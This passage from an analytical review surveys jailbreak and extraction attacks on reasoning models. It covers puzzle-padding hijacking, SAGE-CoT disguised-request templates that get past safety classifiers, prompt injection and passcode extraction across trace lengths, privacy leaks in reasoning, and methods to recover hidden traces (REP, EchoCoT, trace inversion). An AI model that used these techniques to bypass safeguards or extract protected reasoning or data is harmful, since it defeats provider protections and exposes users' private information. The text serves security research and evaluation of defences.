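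Researchers could separate these effects without seeing any traces. They could combine plainly worded requests with puzzles of different lengths, and send the disguised requests without a puzzle. If dilution is responsible, the plain requests should succeed more often when the API reports more reasoning tokens.

### Tests by other researchers

No one appears to have published results for this attack on any model released in 2026, or to have independently replicated it on a reasoning model. The main results in the paper's May 2026 revision still come from the four closed models from 2025. The researchers disclosed the attack to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI before publishing it, and several of these companies were evaluating mitigations, so the original success rates may no longer apply even to models still in service.

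The closest thing to a replication is a baseline in *Unreal Thinking* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested the puzzle attack on three small chat models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. None of them is a reasoning model. The attack succeeded on 9–33% of requests, compared with 1–7% without it. *Unreal Thinking* also uses the name "chain-of-thought hijacking" for its own subject, a backdoor that an attacker trains into a model.

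On these models, the attack had no consistent advantage over the ones that imitate reasoning. It did better than H-CoT on some tests and worse on others, and AutoRAN beat it on the Llama model. Refusal dilution would predict roughly this result for models that don't generate long traces. But a weak reconstruction of the attack could have produced the same figures, and small models may struggle to follow a complicated puzzle prompt.

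### SAGE-CoT: a template that the target writes

*SAGE-CoT* achieves a similar result with a different method. The attacker starts with simple instructions for recovering a disguised message and asks the target to expand them into a more elaborate procedure. The target returns this procedure in its visible answer, and the attacker saves it as a template. A second model helps disguise each harmful request, and the attacker sends the disguised request with the template. The target decodes the request in its reasoning and then answers it.

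To craft a SAGE-CoT ("self-adaptive generated chain-of-thought") template, the attacker needs one ordinary answer from each target model. Each attack then takes a single message, and the attacker reads only the reply. Despite its name, SAGE-CoT fits the definition of a static template attack better than Chain-of-Thought Hijacking does, because the attacker uses the same template for every request to that model.

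The SAGE-CoT paper compared its attack with H-CoT on 50 requests from AdvBench and 54 from StrongREJECT. For models whose reasoning was hidden, it used H-CoT prompts built from their visible answers.

| Target | Source of text for H-CoT | H-CoT, AdvBench / StrongREJECT | SAGE-CoT, AdvBench / StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Answers | 54% / 67% | 78% / 87% |
| o3-mini | Answers | 86% / 54% | 90% / 63% |
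| GPT-5 | Answers | 36% / 31% | 56% / 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Reasoning | 92% / 81% | 94% / 89% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 92% / 65% | 96% / 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning, as displayed | 70% / 72% | 94% / 93% |

SAGE-CoT scored higher in every comparison, though on AdvBench a gap of two percentage points represents a single request. The table doesn't clearly support the submission's claim that H-CoT's results were uneven because it relies on internal traces. H-CoT did well on o3-mini without any reasoning text, and SAGE-CoT's lead was as large on Gemini, where reasoning was available, as on o1-mini, where it wasn't.

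The original H-CoT experiments left open whether the attack needs displayed reasoning. On o1-mini and o3-mini, prompts built from ordinary answers succeeded on 54–86% of requests, so the attack evidently doesn't need displayed reasoning on some models. Nobody ran both versions on the same model, so it is unclear how much the reasoning adds. Li and colleagues made a similar substitution in their automated search, using the replies of OpenAI's models in place of reasoning that the API didn't return. Their search still outperformed older attacks on o1-mini, o3-mini and GPT-5.

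SAGE-CoT's success rates call for some caution because the replies counted as successes may not have been very harmful. The judge scored each reply from 0 to 120 and counted 80 or more as a success. On o1-mini and GPT-5, SAGE-CoT's average score is 80 times its success rate, as it would be if every success had scored exactly 80 and every failure had scored 0.

In an ablation, replacing the expanded template with the simple starting instructions lowered the success rate from 94% to 62% on AdvBench and from 89% to 48% on StrongREJECT. The researchers conclude that the attack benefits from the target's own reasoning ability. But the expanded template is also longer and more detailed, and a template of similar quality from another model might have worked just as well. In that case, the attacker wouldn't need the target to craft the template either.

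Disguising the request also makes the attack harder to filter. On o3-mini, the safety classifier LlamaGuard 3 reduced H-CoT's success rate on AdvBench from 86% to 20%, but SAGE-CoT's only from 90% to 60%. A second classifier, Qwen3Guard, reduced H-CoT's rate to 74% and had no effect on SAGE-CoT's. The researchers attribute the difference to openly harmful wording in H-CoT's prompts. SmoothLLM, a defence that makes small random changes to several copies of a prompt, reduced both rates by about the same amount, to 54% and 56%.

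## An experiment on visible and hidden reasoning

The puzzle attack suggests that long reasoning can weaken a model's refusals. OpenAI had reported nearly the opposite in January 2025. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer and found that most of their attacks succeeded less often. In July, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that this result assumes the attacker can't read the reasoning. When they checked the traces of open-weight models instead of the answers, the models looked much less safe when they reasoned for longer.

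The two results are compatible because they are based on different definitions of a successful attack. A password that appears only in the trace is still useful to an attacker, but an attacker who wants an agent to send an email gains nothing if the agent considers sending it and then decides not to.

### OpenAI's tests, judged by the answer

In the simplest of OpenAI's tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text where the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In others, the attacker hid instructions in a web page or asked for harmful information. The attacker's methods included filling the prompt with examples of compliance and having a second model revise the attack for up to 25 attempts. Zaremba and colleagues varied how much the target reasoned, but didn't train it to resist the attacks.

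On tasks with a clear right answer, the attack success rate usually approached zero as the models reasoned more. Human red-teamers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break a model at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, although the three levels in between hardly differed.

More reasoning made little difference when a second model rewrote harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguous policies, since the attacker could remove the harmful intent from a request and still get related information that the policy allowed. They also found that, at all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in the median case, which fits the puzzle attack. The model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. More reasoning may therefore make a model safer on average, even though an attacker can benefit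 from making it reason for unusually long.

Judging only the answer was reasonable for the arithmetic and web-page tests, because the attacker wanted a particular answer. In one trace that OpenAI published, the model wrote that it could follow the attacker's pattern and answer 42, then concluded that this would be wrong. Reading that trace would not have given the attacker what they wanted. The assumption that traces are hidden matters more when the attacker wants harmful information or secrets from the prompt, though OpenAI didn't test attempts to extract secrets.

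### Wu and colleagues' tests, judged by the trace

Wu and colleagues tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi families. They used budget forcing to control the length of each trace, with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a trace reached its limit, they ended it and made the model answer. If the model tried to stop earlier, they inserted a word that prompted it to continue.

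The prompt injection test used 500 prompts in which a document contained an unrelated question that the model had to ignore. The prompt extraction test used 570 prompts designed to make the model reveal a passcode from its instructions. The third test used 450 harmful requests. Robustness is the share of cases in which the model ignored the question, protected the passcode or refused the request. The researchers measured it separately for the answers and the traces.

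| Test | Robustness of the answer, from 100 to 16,000 tokens | Robustness of the trace, from 100 to 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B rises from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B falls from about 90% to below 20% |
| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B rises from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B falls by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B stays at about 70% | Models fall by 20–40% |

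The examples in the two columns come from different models, so they don't show the gap between answer and trace in any one model. But the averages over all 12 models show the same pattern, with answers becoming more robust or staying about the same while traces became less robust on all three tests. Wu and colleagues call this an inverse scaling law.

The design of the experiment partly explains why the traces got worse. Under budget forcing, a 16,000-token trace starts out like a 100-token trace and then continues, so a passcode that appears in the first 100 tokens is still there at the end. If a test looks for a forbidden string anywhere in the trace, robustness can't increase with length, apart from random variation between runs. The experiment could only show how far it would fall. The answers could get better or worse with length because the model wrote a new one each time.

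The injection figures probably overstate the danger. For each unrelated question, the dataset lists the correct answer as evidence that a model obeyed the injected instruction. For the question of what books are mainly made of, the evidence is the word "paper". If the researchers searched the traces for these words, a model that wrote "paper" in its trace and then ignored the question would have been counted as obeying.

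The longest traces are also somewhat artificial. In *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), three similar models reasoned freely about whether to share personal data, and their traces averaged about 350 tokens. Models write much longer traces on difficult tasks, but an attacker can't normally force a model to keep reasoning after it has reached a conclusion.

### How the risk could grow with length

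Wu and colleagues support their finding with a short argument from probability. Let M be the set of forbidden tokens, such as parts of a secret, and let E_L be the event that at least one of the first L tokens belongs to M. Every longer trace contains the shorter one, so

P(E_L) ≤ P(E_(L+1))

This holds for any model. To say how fast the risk grows, they add an assumption: at every step, whatever the model has written so far, the next token has at least a probability p of being forbidden. The chance of getting through one token safely is then at most 1 − p, and the chance of getting through all L tokens safely is at most (1 − p)^L. Therefore

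P(E_L) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

Suppose p is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. For traces of 100 and 16,000 tokens, the bound gives

1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 0.01

1 − 0.9999^16,000 ≈ 0.80

A risk of about 1% in a short trace becomes at least 80% in a long one. The tokens don't have to be independent, because p is a minimum over everything the model might have written before.

This constant minimum is a strong assumption. Even if a model has decided not to mention the passcode and has spent the last 10,000 tokens on something else, its chance of revealing the passcode in the next token must still be at least p. Language models usually give every token some probability, so a minimum above zero may exist, but it could be tiny. If p were one in a trillion, the bound for 16,000 tokens would be about one in 60 million, which would be correct but too small to matter in practice.

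The risk is more likely concentrated at certain points, such as when the model restates the question. Green and colleagues examined 100 traces that contained private data and classified about 75% of the leaks as simple recall of one item. For example, when asked for the user's age, the model began by stating it. Further reasoning may then repeat the leak without adding a new one.

*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) tested how reasoning length affects leaks of personal data, such as phone numbers and credit card numbers, with limits from 0 to 1,035 reasoning tokens. For most models, leakage jumped as soon as they could reason and then levelled off. If every token carried the same risk, leakage would normally keep rising with length, although models that already leaked more than 90% of the time had little room to get worse.

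OpenAI's o3 was the exception, with leakage rising from almost zero to 53% between 138 and 1,035 tokens. Ahrend and colleagues think this is because the lower limits cut off many of its responses. If so, the rise doesn't show a steady risk per token either. Their longest limit was less than a tenth of Wu and colleagues', and they counted leaks in the answer as well as the reasoning. The results therefore cast doubt on the constant minimum for short traces, but don't show what happens over 16,000 tokens.

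Training can also reduce the risk. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six models to follow instructions about the format, style and method of their reasoning, using separate weight adjustments for the reasoning and the answer. The training examples didn't mention privacy, but privacy scores for the trace and answer together rose by about 22 percentage points on average on each of two benchmarks, and by 51.9 points in the best case. The models sometimes became less useful, however.

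Instructions alone did much less for untrained models. When Green and colleagues told models to replace personal data in their reasoning with placeholders, seven of the eight used placeholders in at most about 1% of traces.

### What the attacker gains from reading the trace

Wu and colleagues counted unsafe text in the traces, but they didn't test an attacker who read the traces and exploited them. They also acknowledge using no attacks designed to target the reasoning. How serious these omissions are depends on what the attacker wants.

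The lack of an attacker hardly matters for stolen secrets. A passcode is as useful in a trace as in an answer, so a leak in a visible trace is already a successful attack. An attacker with only API access doesn't always need the raw trace, because a summary of it can repeat the secret. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed passwords in its answers to unauthorised users, but often revealed them in the reasoning summaries that Google's API returned.

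The evidence on harmful content is weaker. A trace can contain dangerous instructions that the answer leaves out, as Panfilov and colleagues later found in reasoning that providers had hidden. But Wu and colleagues' automatic judge only classified text as compliance or refusal, without assessing whether anyone could use the information. A trace that outlines a dangerous method may omit the details needed to carry it out.

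In prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the final answer or make an agent do something. An injected instruction that affects only the reasoning is a failed attack, and Wu and colleagues agree that low robustness in the trace matters less in practice here. The attacker might still read the trace to learn why an injection failed and improve it, much as AutoRAN is designed to do with refusals, but this experiment didn't test whether that helps.

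### Private data in visible traces

Green and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison for private data, because they measured the answers and traces of the same three models. Increasing the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens made the answers about 10 percentage points more private on average, but the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12 points.

Part of the improvement in the answers came from general caution. Two of the models also became less likely to share data that the task required, and their usefulness scores fell by 7.8 and 3.5 points. A model that refuses more often will look safer in any test that doesn't also measure usefulness.

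Removing private data from the reasoning also has a drawback. When Green and colleagues replaced the data with placeholders before the model wrote its answer, the answers became about 3 points more private but 8 points less useful. A provider could avoid this loss by censoring only the copy of the trace that it displays, but it is difficult to find everything that needs to be removed. Ahrend and colleagues compared several automatic detectors and found that none worked best on every model. All of them performed poorly on DeepSeek-R1, where the best detector scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with nearly perfect scores on Llama 3.3.

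No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the full test up to 16,000 tokens. The closest recent work compares models with reasoning switched on and off. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) set up fictional assistants for organisations such as hospitals and tax offices. Each assistant had the records of three people and was allowed to disclose each person's data only to that person. The attacker was a logged-in user who asked for someone else's data.

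Depending on the model, 3–49% of complete replies leaked a protected record only in the reasoning. Switching on reasoning reduced leaks in Qwen3 8B's answers from 55% to 42% of replies, but 65% of replies contained a leak in either the answer or the trace. Wu and colleagues found the same split between answers and traces. Apertus 8B got worse on both measures, with leaks in its answers rising from 69% to 79% of replies and its total rising to 87%. An extra instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference to trace-only leaks in any model.

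Other studies also disagree about whether reasoning makes answers more private. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) found that reasoning reduced leakage in final responses from 89% to 81% across four models, although some sensitive conclusions then appeared only in the trace. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) found that reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's leakage from 74% to 84% when the model had no added protection.

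*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests that results are mixed partly because extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B improved in Otroshi Shahreza's test and got worse in *Beyond Refusal*. The kind of leak may matter more. Otroshi Shahreza looked for identifiers copied from a record, which a model can learn to withhold. *Beyond Refusal* measured sensitive information that could be inferred, and a model that reasons better is also better at inferring it.

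### When hiding the trace does not help

Hiding the trace prevents attackers from reading a secret directly in it, although contestants in a 2025 competition got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal some of their hidden reasoning. Hiding the trace offers no protection if the reasoning itself causes the harm.

Wu and colleagues told models that they could call simulated outside functions while reasoning, then gave them 750 examples in which retrieved content was written to trigger an unwanted call. Phi-4-reasoning resisted every attempt with a limit of 100 tokens, but only about 87% with a limit of 8,000. In a real system, the server might execute such a call before the model finished reasoning, and the model couldn't then undo it by rejecting the call in its answer. The attacker would need to write the retrieved content but wouldn't have to read anything the model wrote.

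The test is only a proof of concept. The models had no built-in ability to call tools while reasoning, and a call in the trace was just text. The perfect score at 100 tokens may partly reflect too little space to write a call. OpenAI's web-page test found that more reasoning reduced the success of injections to zero in most settings, but the attacker in that test only wanted the answer to contain a particular word. Neither experiment shows how a commercial agent with real tools would behave, and Wu and colleagues call for tests on such models.

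Reasoning can also leak information through the answer, without the attacker seeing any of the trace. Otroshi Shahreza had users ask whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 32B refused to answer about 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. For most people without a diagnosis, it answered with a plain "no". The model checked the diagnosis in its reasoning before deciding whether to refuse. If half of the people in the records had a diagnosis, a refusal would mean a 75% chance that the person asked about had one.

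Reasoning that stays in the conversation can cause leaks later. In another of Otroshi Shahreza's tests, the prompt at the second turn no longer contained the protected record but still contained the model's earlier reasoning about it. When the user asked what the model had found, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations. Apertus 8B did so in 2 of 22, and most of the other models almost never did.

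## Recovering or approximating hidden reasoning through ordinary queries

Hiding a trace protects its contents only if an attacker can't get them by asking the model. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a contest in which participants tried to make OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their hidden reasoning. They reportedly succeeded at least 10 times with each model in fewer than 8,000 attempts, an average of at least one success per 800 attempts. If the true rate is close to that minimum, it is far too low for collecting traces in bulk.

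Three studies from 2026 tried to get hidden reasoning more systematically. In each, the attacker has an ordinary API account and starts without the target's trace, but the results vary widely. Near-verbatim recovery reproduces the trace almost word for word. Partial recovery yields some of its steps or wording. A plausible reconstruction is reasoning that fits the question and the answer, whether or not the target followed it. These kinds of result can look equally convincing, so telling them apart requires the true trace.

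### Normal reasoning, reasoning under attack and exposed text

*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes Reasoning Exposure Prompting (REP), a method intended to make a model state its reasoning in its visible answer. The attacker puts a few worked examples before the question, each with reasoning included in the visible reply. Another model writes the examples, so the attacker doesn't need a trace from the target.

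Suppose the target replies with a page of working. It may have copied its hidden trace, or it may have solved the problem again for the reader. The unusual prompt may also have changed how it reasoned in the first place. To separate these possibilities, Lu and colleagues compare three texts:

- r0, the internal trace when someone asks the question normally
- r1, the internal trace when the attacker asks it
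- r2, the exposed text in the visible answer

If the model's answer to the attack (r2) matches its reasoning in that exchange (r1), the model has disclosed that reasoning. If r1 also matches its reasoning without the attack (r0), the attack hasn't changed the reasoning much. An API customer of a model with hidden reasoning sees only r2, so nobody outside the company can make either comparison. Lu and colleagues therefore ran open-weight models and recorded all three texts.

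They measured overlap mainly with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If LCS is the length of that sequence, the standard formula is

ROUGE-L(a, b) = 2 × LCS(a, b) / (|a| + |b|)

Identical texts score 1. With Qwen3-14B as the target and 500 questions, the scores were as follows:

| Texts compared | Plain request to repeat the reasoning | REP |
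|---|---|---|
| Under attack and exposed (r1, r2) | 0.132 | 0.482 |
| Normal and exposed (r0, r2) | 0.162 | 0.288 |
| Normal and under attack (r0, r1) | 0.379 | 0.263 |

REP made the exposed text much closer to the reasoning from the same exchange, but it also moved that reasoning further from what the model would produce for an ordinary user. Two normal runs of the same question would also differ, and without a score for such a pair, it is hard to say how much of the 0.263 is due to the attack.

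Part of the improvement comes from length. In a related test on the same model, the plain request produced an average of 320 tokens of exposed reasoning and REP produced 1,115. A short restatement can't score well on ROUGE-L against a long trace, however accurate it is. When Lu and colleagues had a language model compare the individual steps instead, the plain request scored 0.907 out of 1 against the normal reasoning and REP scored 0.942, so an attacker who wanted only the main steps of the model's normal solution would have gained little from REP. The gain was larger against the reasoning from the same run, where REP raised the step score from 0.654 to 0.980.

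### Whether the exposed text is a copy

Text copied from a trace should resemble that trace much more than it resembles traces from other runs on the same question. Lu and colleagues tested this by attacking the model several times per question. For Qwen3-14B, the exposed text had a similarity score of 0.197 with the trace from its own run and 0.181 with traces from other runs. The gap was about as small for Qwen3-32B. The most similar trace came from the right run about a third of the time. The paper doesn't give the number of runs per question, but if it was three, random guessing would do about as well.

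This result suggests that much of the exposed text was typical reasoning for the question rather than a transcript. Some of it was clearly copied, since the exposed text in the paper's published example, an easy probability question, follows the internal trace almost word for word. The scores are also unstable. For the same model and form of attack, the overlap between the internal trace and the exposed text is 0.482 in the comparison of prompt formats, 0.618 in the tests across datasets, which used full-length traces, and 0.730 in the comparison of measures.

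The three-way comparison sometimes supports a different conclusion from the researchers'. Qwen3.6-27B evidently disclosed its reasoning under attack, but the attack had changed that reasoning. The researchers call the model "essentially immune" because its exposed text scored only 0.158 against its normal reasoning. The same text scored 0.621 against the reasoning under attack, one of the highest figures for any model.

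None of these models had a provider's protections. The only defence in the main tests was an instruction to keep the reasoning inside its own block, but a company can also train a model to refuse such requests or filter its output. An attack that gets past the instruction is therefore only weak evidence that commercial systems are vulnerable.

The researchers state in the main text that they did not elicit hidden reasoning from closed commercial models, but in an appendix they report using the method on Gemini 3.5 Flash through its public API. They trained a student model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the resulting text. The student's score rose from 77.9% to 81.9% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 41.0% to 56.6% on mathematics problems from JEE, an Indian entrance exam. The text was clearly useful for training, but it could have been a detailed explanation that Gemini wrote for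 the reader, because the researchers had no hidden trace to compare it with.

### EchoCoT: reasoning written into a tool call

Many providers drop a model's reasoning trace when a new turn begins but keep it in context between tool calls, because the model needs its earlier reasoning while it works with tools. *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) exploits this with a tool supplied by the attacker. The target model solves a question and then writes an account of its reasoning into the tool call, which the attacker can read. The first account is usually short and tidy, so the attacker uses the tool's replies to press the model for a fuller one.

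The attacker can't see how close an account is to the hidden trace, but can use the reported token count and any reasoning summary as clues. With ĉ for the extracted text and c* for the hidden trace, the length error is

E = | |ĉ| / |c*| − 1 |

An extraction of 900 tokens from a 1,000-token trace has an error of 0.1. The attacker can also check how many of the summary's words appear in the extracted text. Another language model uses these two scores to improve the tool's replies over a set of practice questions. The finished replies are the same for every question, so the attack is a static template, though crafting it required feedback from the target. During the attack, the attacker still uses the token count to choose the best of up to three accounts.

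Qu and colleagues first attacked three open-weight models whose traces they could check. They counted an extraction as near-verbatim if its length was within 10% of the target's and at least 90% of the target's tokens appeared in exactly matching passages. On 360 test questions, the share that met both conditions depended heavily on the attacker's feedback:

| How the attacker prepared the replies | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-Plus | GLM-5.2 |
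|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 36.1% | 1.7% | 20.8% |
| Optimised with token counts | 50.6% | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Optimised with token counts and summaries | 66.4% | 30.8% | 41.9% |

These results are much stronger than REP's, which met the same standard on 0.3–1.9% of questions. For one physics question, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced a 21,106-token trace with only notational differences, in 3 of 1,132 lines.

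The table also gives the clearest evidence so far of how much reasoning summaries help an attacker. Adding summaries to the feedback raised the success rate by 16 to 26 percentage points, while on GLM-5.2 token counts alone did slightly worse than the handwritten replies. The summaries in this test, written by GPT-4.1-mini, were about a fifth to a quarter of the trace's length, so summaries that leave out more would probably help less.

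### What agreement of final answers shows

The trace that EchoCoT targets isn't exactly what the model would write for an ordinary user, because the prompt also asks it to use the tool. Qu and colleagues argue that the core reasoning is the same, since the final answers during the attack matched the model's normal answers 84.2–93.0% of the time. They measured this agreement on the three open-weight models, not on the proprietary ones.

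Matching answers are weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same, because a model can reach the same answer through different reasoning. They also don't show whether the extracted text is accurate. In the same experiment, REP's answers matched 88–93% of the time, although it hardly ever recovered a trace. Comparing normal reasoning directly with reasoning under attack, as Lu and colleagues did, would be more informative here, ideally with two normal runs as a baseline.

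### Five proprietary models

Qu and colleagues then attacked three Gemini models and two Claude models with 400 questions each. According to the paper's references, the Gemini models were Flash and Flash-Lite versions, which are smaller than Google's Pro models. The original requests worked less well on these five models, so the researchers added text that imitates a model's own reasoning, an idea they took from Ye and colleagues.

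| Target | Length within 10% | Length within 30% | Summary claims supported | Summary words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 58.5% | 95% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 32.0% | 61.8% | 93% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3% | 30.1% | 85% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 78.0% | 99% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.0% | 82.8% | 99% | 84% |

The last two columns are averages over only those extractions that were within 30% of the reported length and for which the API also returned a summary. The API rarely returned summaries for Opus 4.6, so its averages cover 95 of the 400 questions.

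These figures show that the models wrote long accounts consistent with what the APIs revealed about the hidden traces, but don't establish near-verbatim recovery. A model that solved the problem again in full would also cover most of the claims in a summary of its first solution. The researchers could have checked for this by scoring a fresh solution, or the model's ordinary visible answer, against the same summary. A matching length is harder to explain this way, but the attacker chose the account with the best-fitting length from up to three.

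The link between the summary scores and the true trace is also fairly weak. On the open-weight models, where Qu and colleagues could check, the share of summary words recovered had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the overlap between the extracted text and the real trace. From the same data, they estimated that 32% of the Sonnet 4.6 extractions in the table's last column and 39% of those from Opus 4.6 had a word overlap of at least 0.9 with the hidden trace, compared with at most 9% of those from any Gemini model. The estimate assumes that Google's and Anthropic's summaries relate to their traces in the same way as GPT-4.1-mini's did.

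The Claude results may be better than the length column suggests. For both models, the typical extraction was about 20% shorter than the reported token count, but Qu and colleagues had to count the extracted tokens with a public tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) because Anthropic's isn't available. If Claude's tokeniser splits text more finely, even a perfect copy would appear too short by a roughly constant proportion.

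Some of the extracted text doesn't look like a normal answer. An account from Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, included an imaginary Google search and switched to Chinese while trying to recall a textbook. The researchers treat such features as a sign that the text reflects real hidden reasoning. That is reasonable for individual passages, but these features can't show how much of a trace the model left out or rewrote.

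### Removing the clues

Qu and colleagues also tested defences a provider could use, with 100 questions and the three open-weight models. With no defence, the average rate of near-verbatim recovery was 46%. Deleting the trace from the context after the first tool call reduced the rate to zero, which confirms that the models were copying a trace still in their context. But deleting it would also prevent a model from continuing its own work across tool calls.

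Hiding only the number of reasoning tokens reduced the attack's success rate to 15%, but the rate rose to 30% when the attacker estimated that number from the total usage and re-optimised the replies. When the API returned no usage figures, the rate was 12–15%, but customers would probably object to this because providers bill by the token. A system prompt that told the model not to reveal its reasoning worked better, reducing the rate to 5% at first and 10% after the attacker adapted. Token counts therefore make the attack more effective, but some models will copy their reasoning even for an attacker who has no feedback.

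The GPT-5.6 models also keep their reasoning across turns, so tool calls may not be the only way to recover it. Qu and colleagues didn't test those models or the newer Claude models that can refuse to reproduce their reasoning.

### Trace inversion: reasoning the target never wrote

An attacker who wants to train a model may not need the target's actual reasoning traces. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, train an inversion model to generate a trace that fits a question, the target's answer and, if available, a summary of the target's reasoning. The attacker only has to ask the target ordinary questions.

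The attacker first collects traces from a surrogate model and summarises them in the target's style. The inversion model then learns to recover each surrogate trace r from the question x, the summary b and the answer y, by minimising

−log P(r | x, b, y)

Finally, the attacker gives it the target's answers and summaries, and trains a student on the traces that it writes. Without a summary, the inversion model learns to work backwards from the surrogate's answers to its traces:

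P(r | x, y) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r) / P(y | x)

Many traces can lead to one answer, and this formula favours the ones that the surrogate would have written. Even if the training works perfectly, it produces only a plausible reconstruction. A summary narrows the possibilities but still leaves out most of the wording.

Zhang and colleagues could compare their synthetic traces with real ones only when the target was DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning is visible. With a much weaker surrogate, the synthetic traces were 81% as long as the real ones and had a word overlap of 53%, compared with 49% when the inversion model had no summary. These overlap scores largely ignore word order, and texts about the same problem share many words. Qu and colleagues tested a similar method, in which a language model wrote traces from answers and summaries. Only 9–16% of the target's tokens appeared in exactly matching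 passages, and no extraction was near-verbatim.

### The GPT-5.4 mini experiment

For the commercial test, Zhang and colleagues sent 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini for $173 and collected its answers and summaries. They used two surrogates, R1 and a small model distilled from it, labelled "weak" below. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. JEEBench, the second test here, also includes physics and chemistry questions.

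| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| R1's own traces and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Inverted traces, R1 as surrogate | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| Weak surrogate's own traces and answers | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Inverted traces, weak surrogate | 73.2% | 31.6% |

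The main result is that the student scored 76.0% on MATH500 when trained with inverted traces, compared with 68.4% when trained on answers alone. Part of this difference arises because training on answers alone lowered the student's score. Training with inverted traces raised the score by 4.8 percentage points over its score before training.

R1 also contributed to these results. An attacker with R1's traces could have trained the student on them directly and reached 72.2% on MATH500 and the same 43.7% on JEEBench, so inversion added 3.8 points on MATH500 and nothing on JEEBench. With a different student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, inversion did worse than R1's own traces on both MATH500 (52.4% against 59.6%) and JEEBench (19.9% against 23.8%). R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini at these tests, so the attacker had little to gain from GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning.

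The weak surrogate provides better evidence. Its own traces made the student worse, but inverted traces built on the same surrogate improved the student by 2.0 points on MATH500 and 3.3 on JEEBench. The improvement probably came from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. The inversion model might also have contributed, because it has 7 billion parameters and the weak surrogate has only 1.5 billion. Applying the inversion model to the weak surrogate's own answers would have shown how much it contributed.

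When the researchers withheld the summaries and used R1 as the surrogate, the student scored 71.8% on MATH500, about the same as with no training, and 41.6% on JEEBench. So removing summaries would have lowered this attacker's scores by only a few points.

### Which goals each kind of text serves

| Attack | What the attacker needs besides an account | What the attacker gets | Best evidence about accuracy |
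|---|---|---|---|
| REP | Example traces from another model | Partial recovery, occasionally a close copy | Internal traces of open-weight models |
| EchoCoT | A tool that the target can call; token counts and summaries help | Near-verbatim recovery on some open-weight models, uncertain on closed ones | Internal traces of three open-weight models |
| Trace inversion | Traces from a surrogate, and hardware to train two models | Plausible reconstruction | R1's visible traces |

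A competitor can use any of these to copy a model's capabilities, because a trace doesn't have to be authentic to be useful. In both distillation studies, real traces weren't the best training material for MATH500. Lu and colleagues' student scored 70.3% when trained on Qwen3-14B's internal traces and 72.4% when trained on the exposed text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that real traces contain dead ends, which inversion removes. However, MATH500 is an easy test, and both groups' student already scored about 71% before distillation. On the JEE mathematics problems, Lu and colleagues' student scored 48.5% with internal traces and 33.5% with exposed ones, so authentic reasoning may be more useful on some tasks.

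Someone looking for a password or private data needs the actual text. Recovering part of it is enough if that part includes the secret, but an inversion model can't supply a password that appears in neither the answer nor the summary.

Partial recovery is also enough to forge reasoning, as CoT Forgery showed. Inverted traces would be a poor substitute because they copy the surrogate's style.

Recovered reasoning is less clearly useful for jailbreaks. In principle, an attacker could learn from a recovered trace why a model refused a request. But the three studies used mathematics, science, coding and logic questions, and a model that has just refused a harmful request may also refuse to explain itself in detail.

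Researchers who want to know how a closed model really reasons have the most demanding goal, because an invented or rewritten step would mislead them. They need a near-verbatim copy of the reasoning and a way to confirm it. Panfilov and colleagues came closer to this by decoding encrypted reasoning blocks than any attacker has by prompting the target model itself.

### Companies' reports of distillation campaigns

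In February 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all said that others had tried to copy their models through large numbers of queries. The companies have a commercial interest in the subject, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind their claims.

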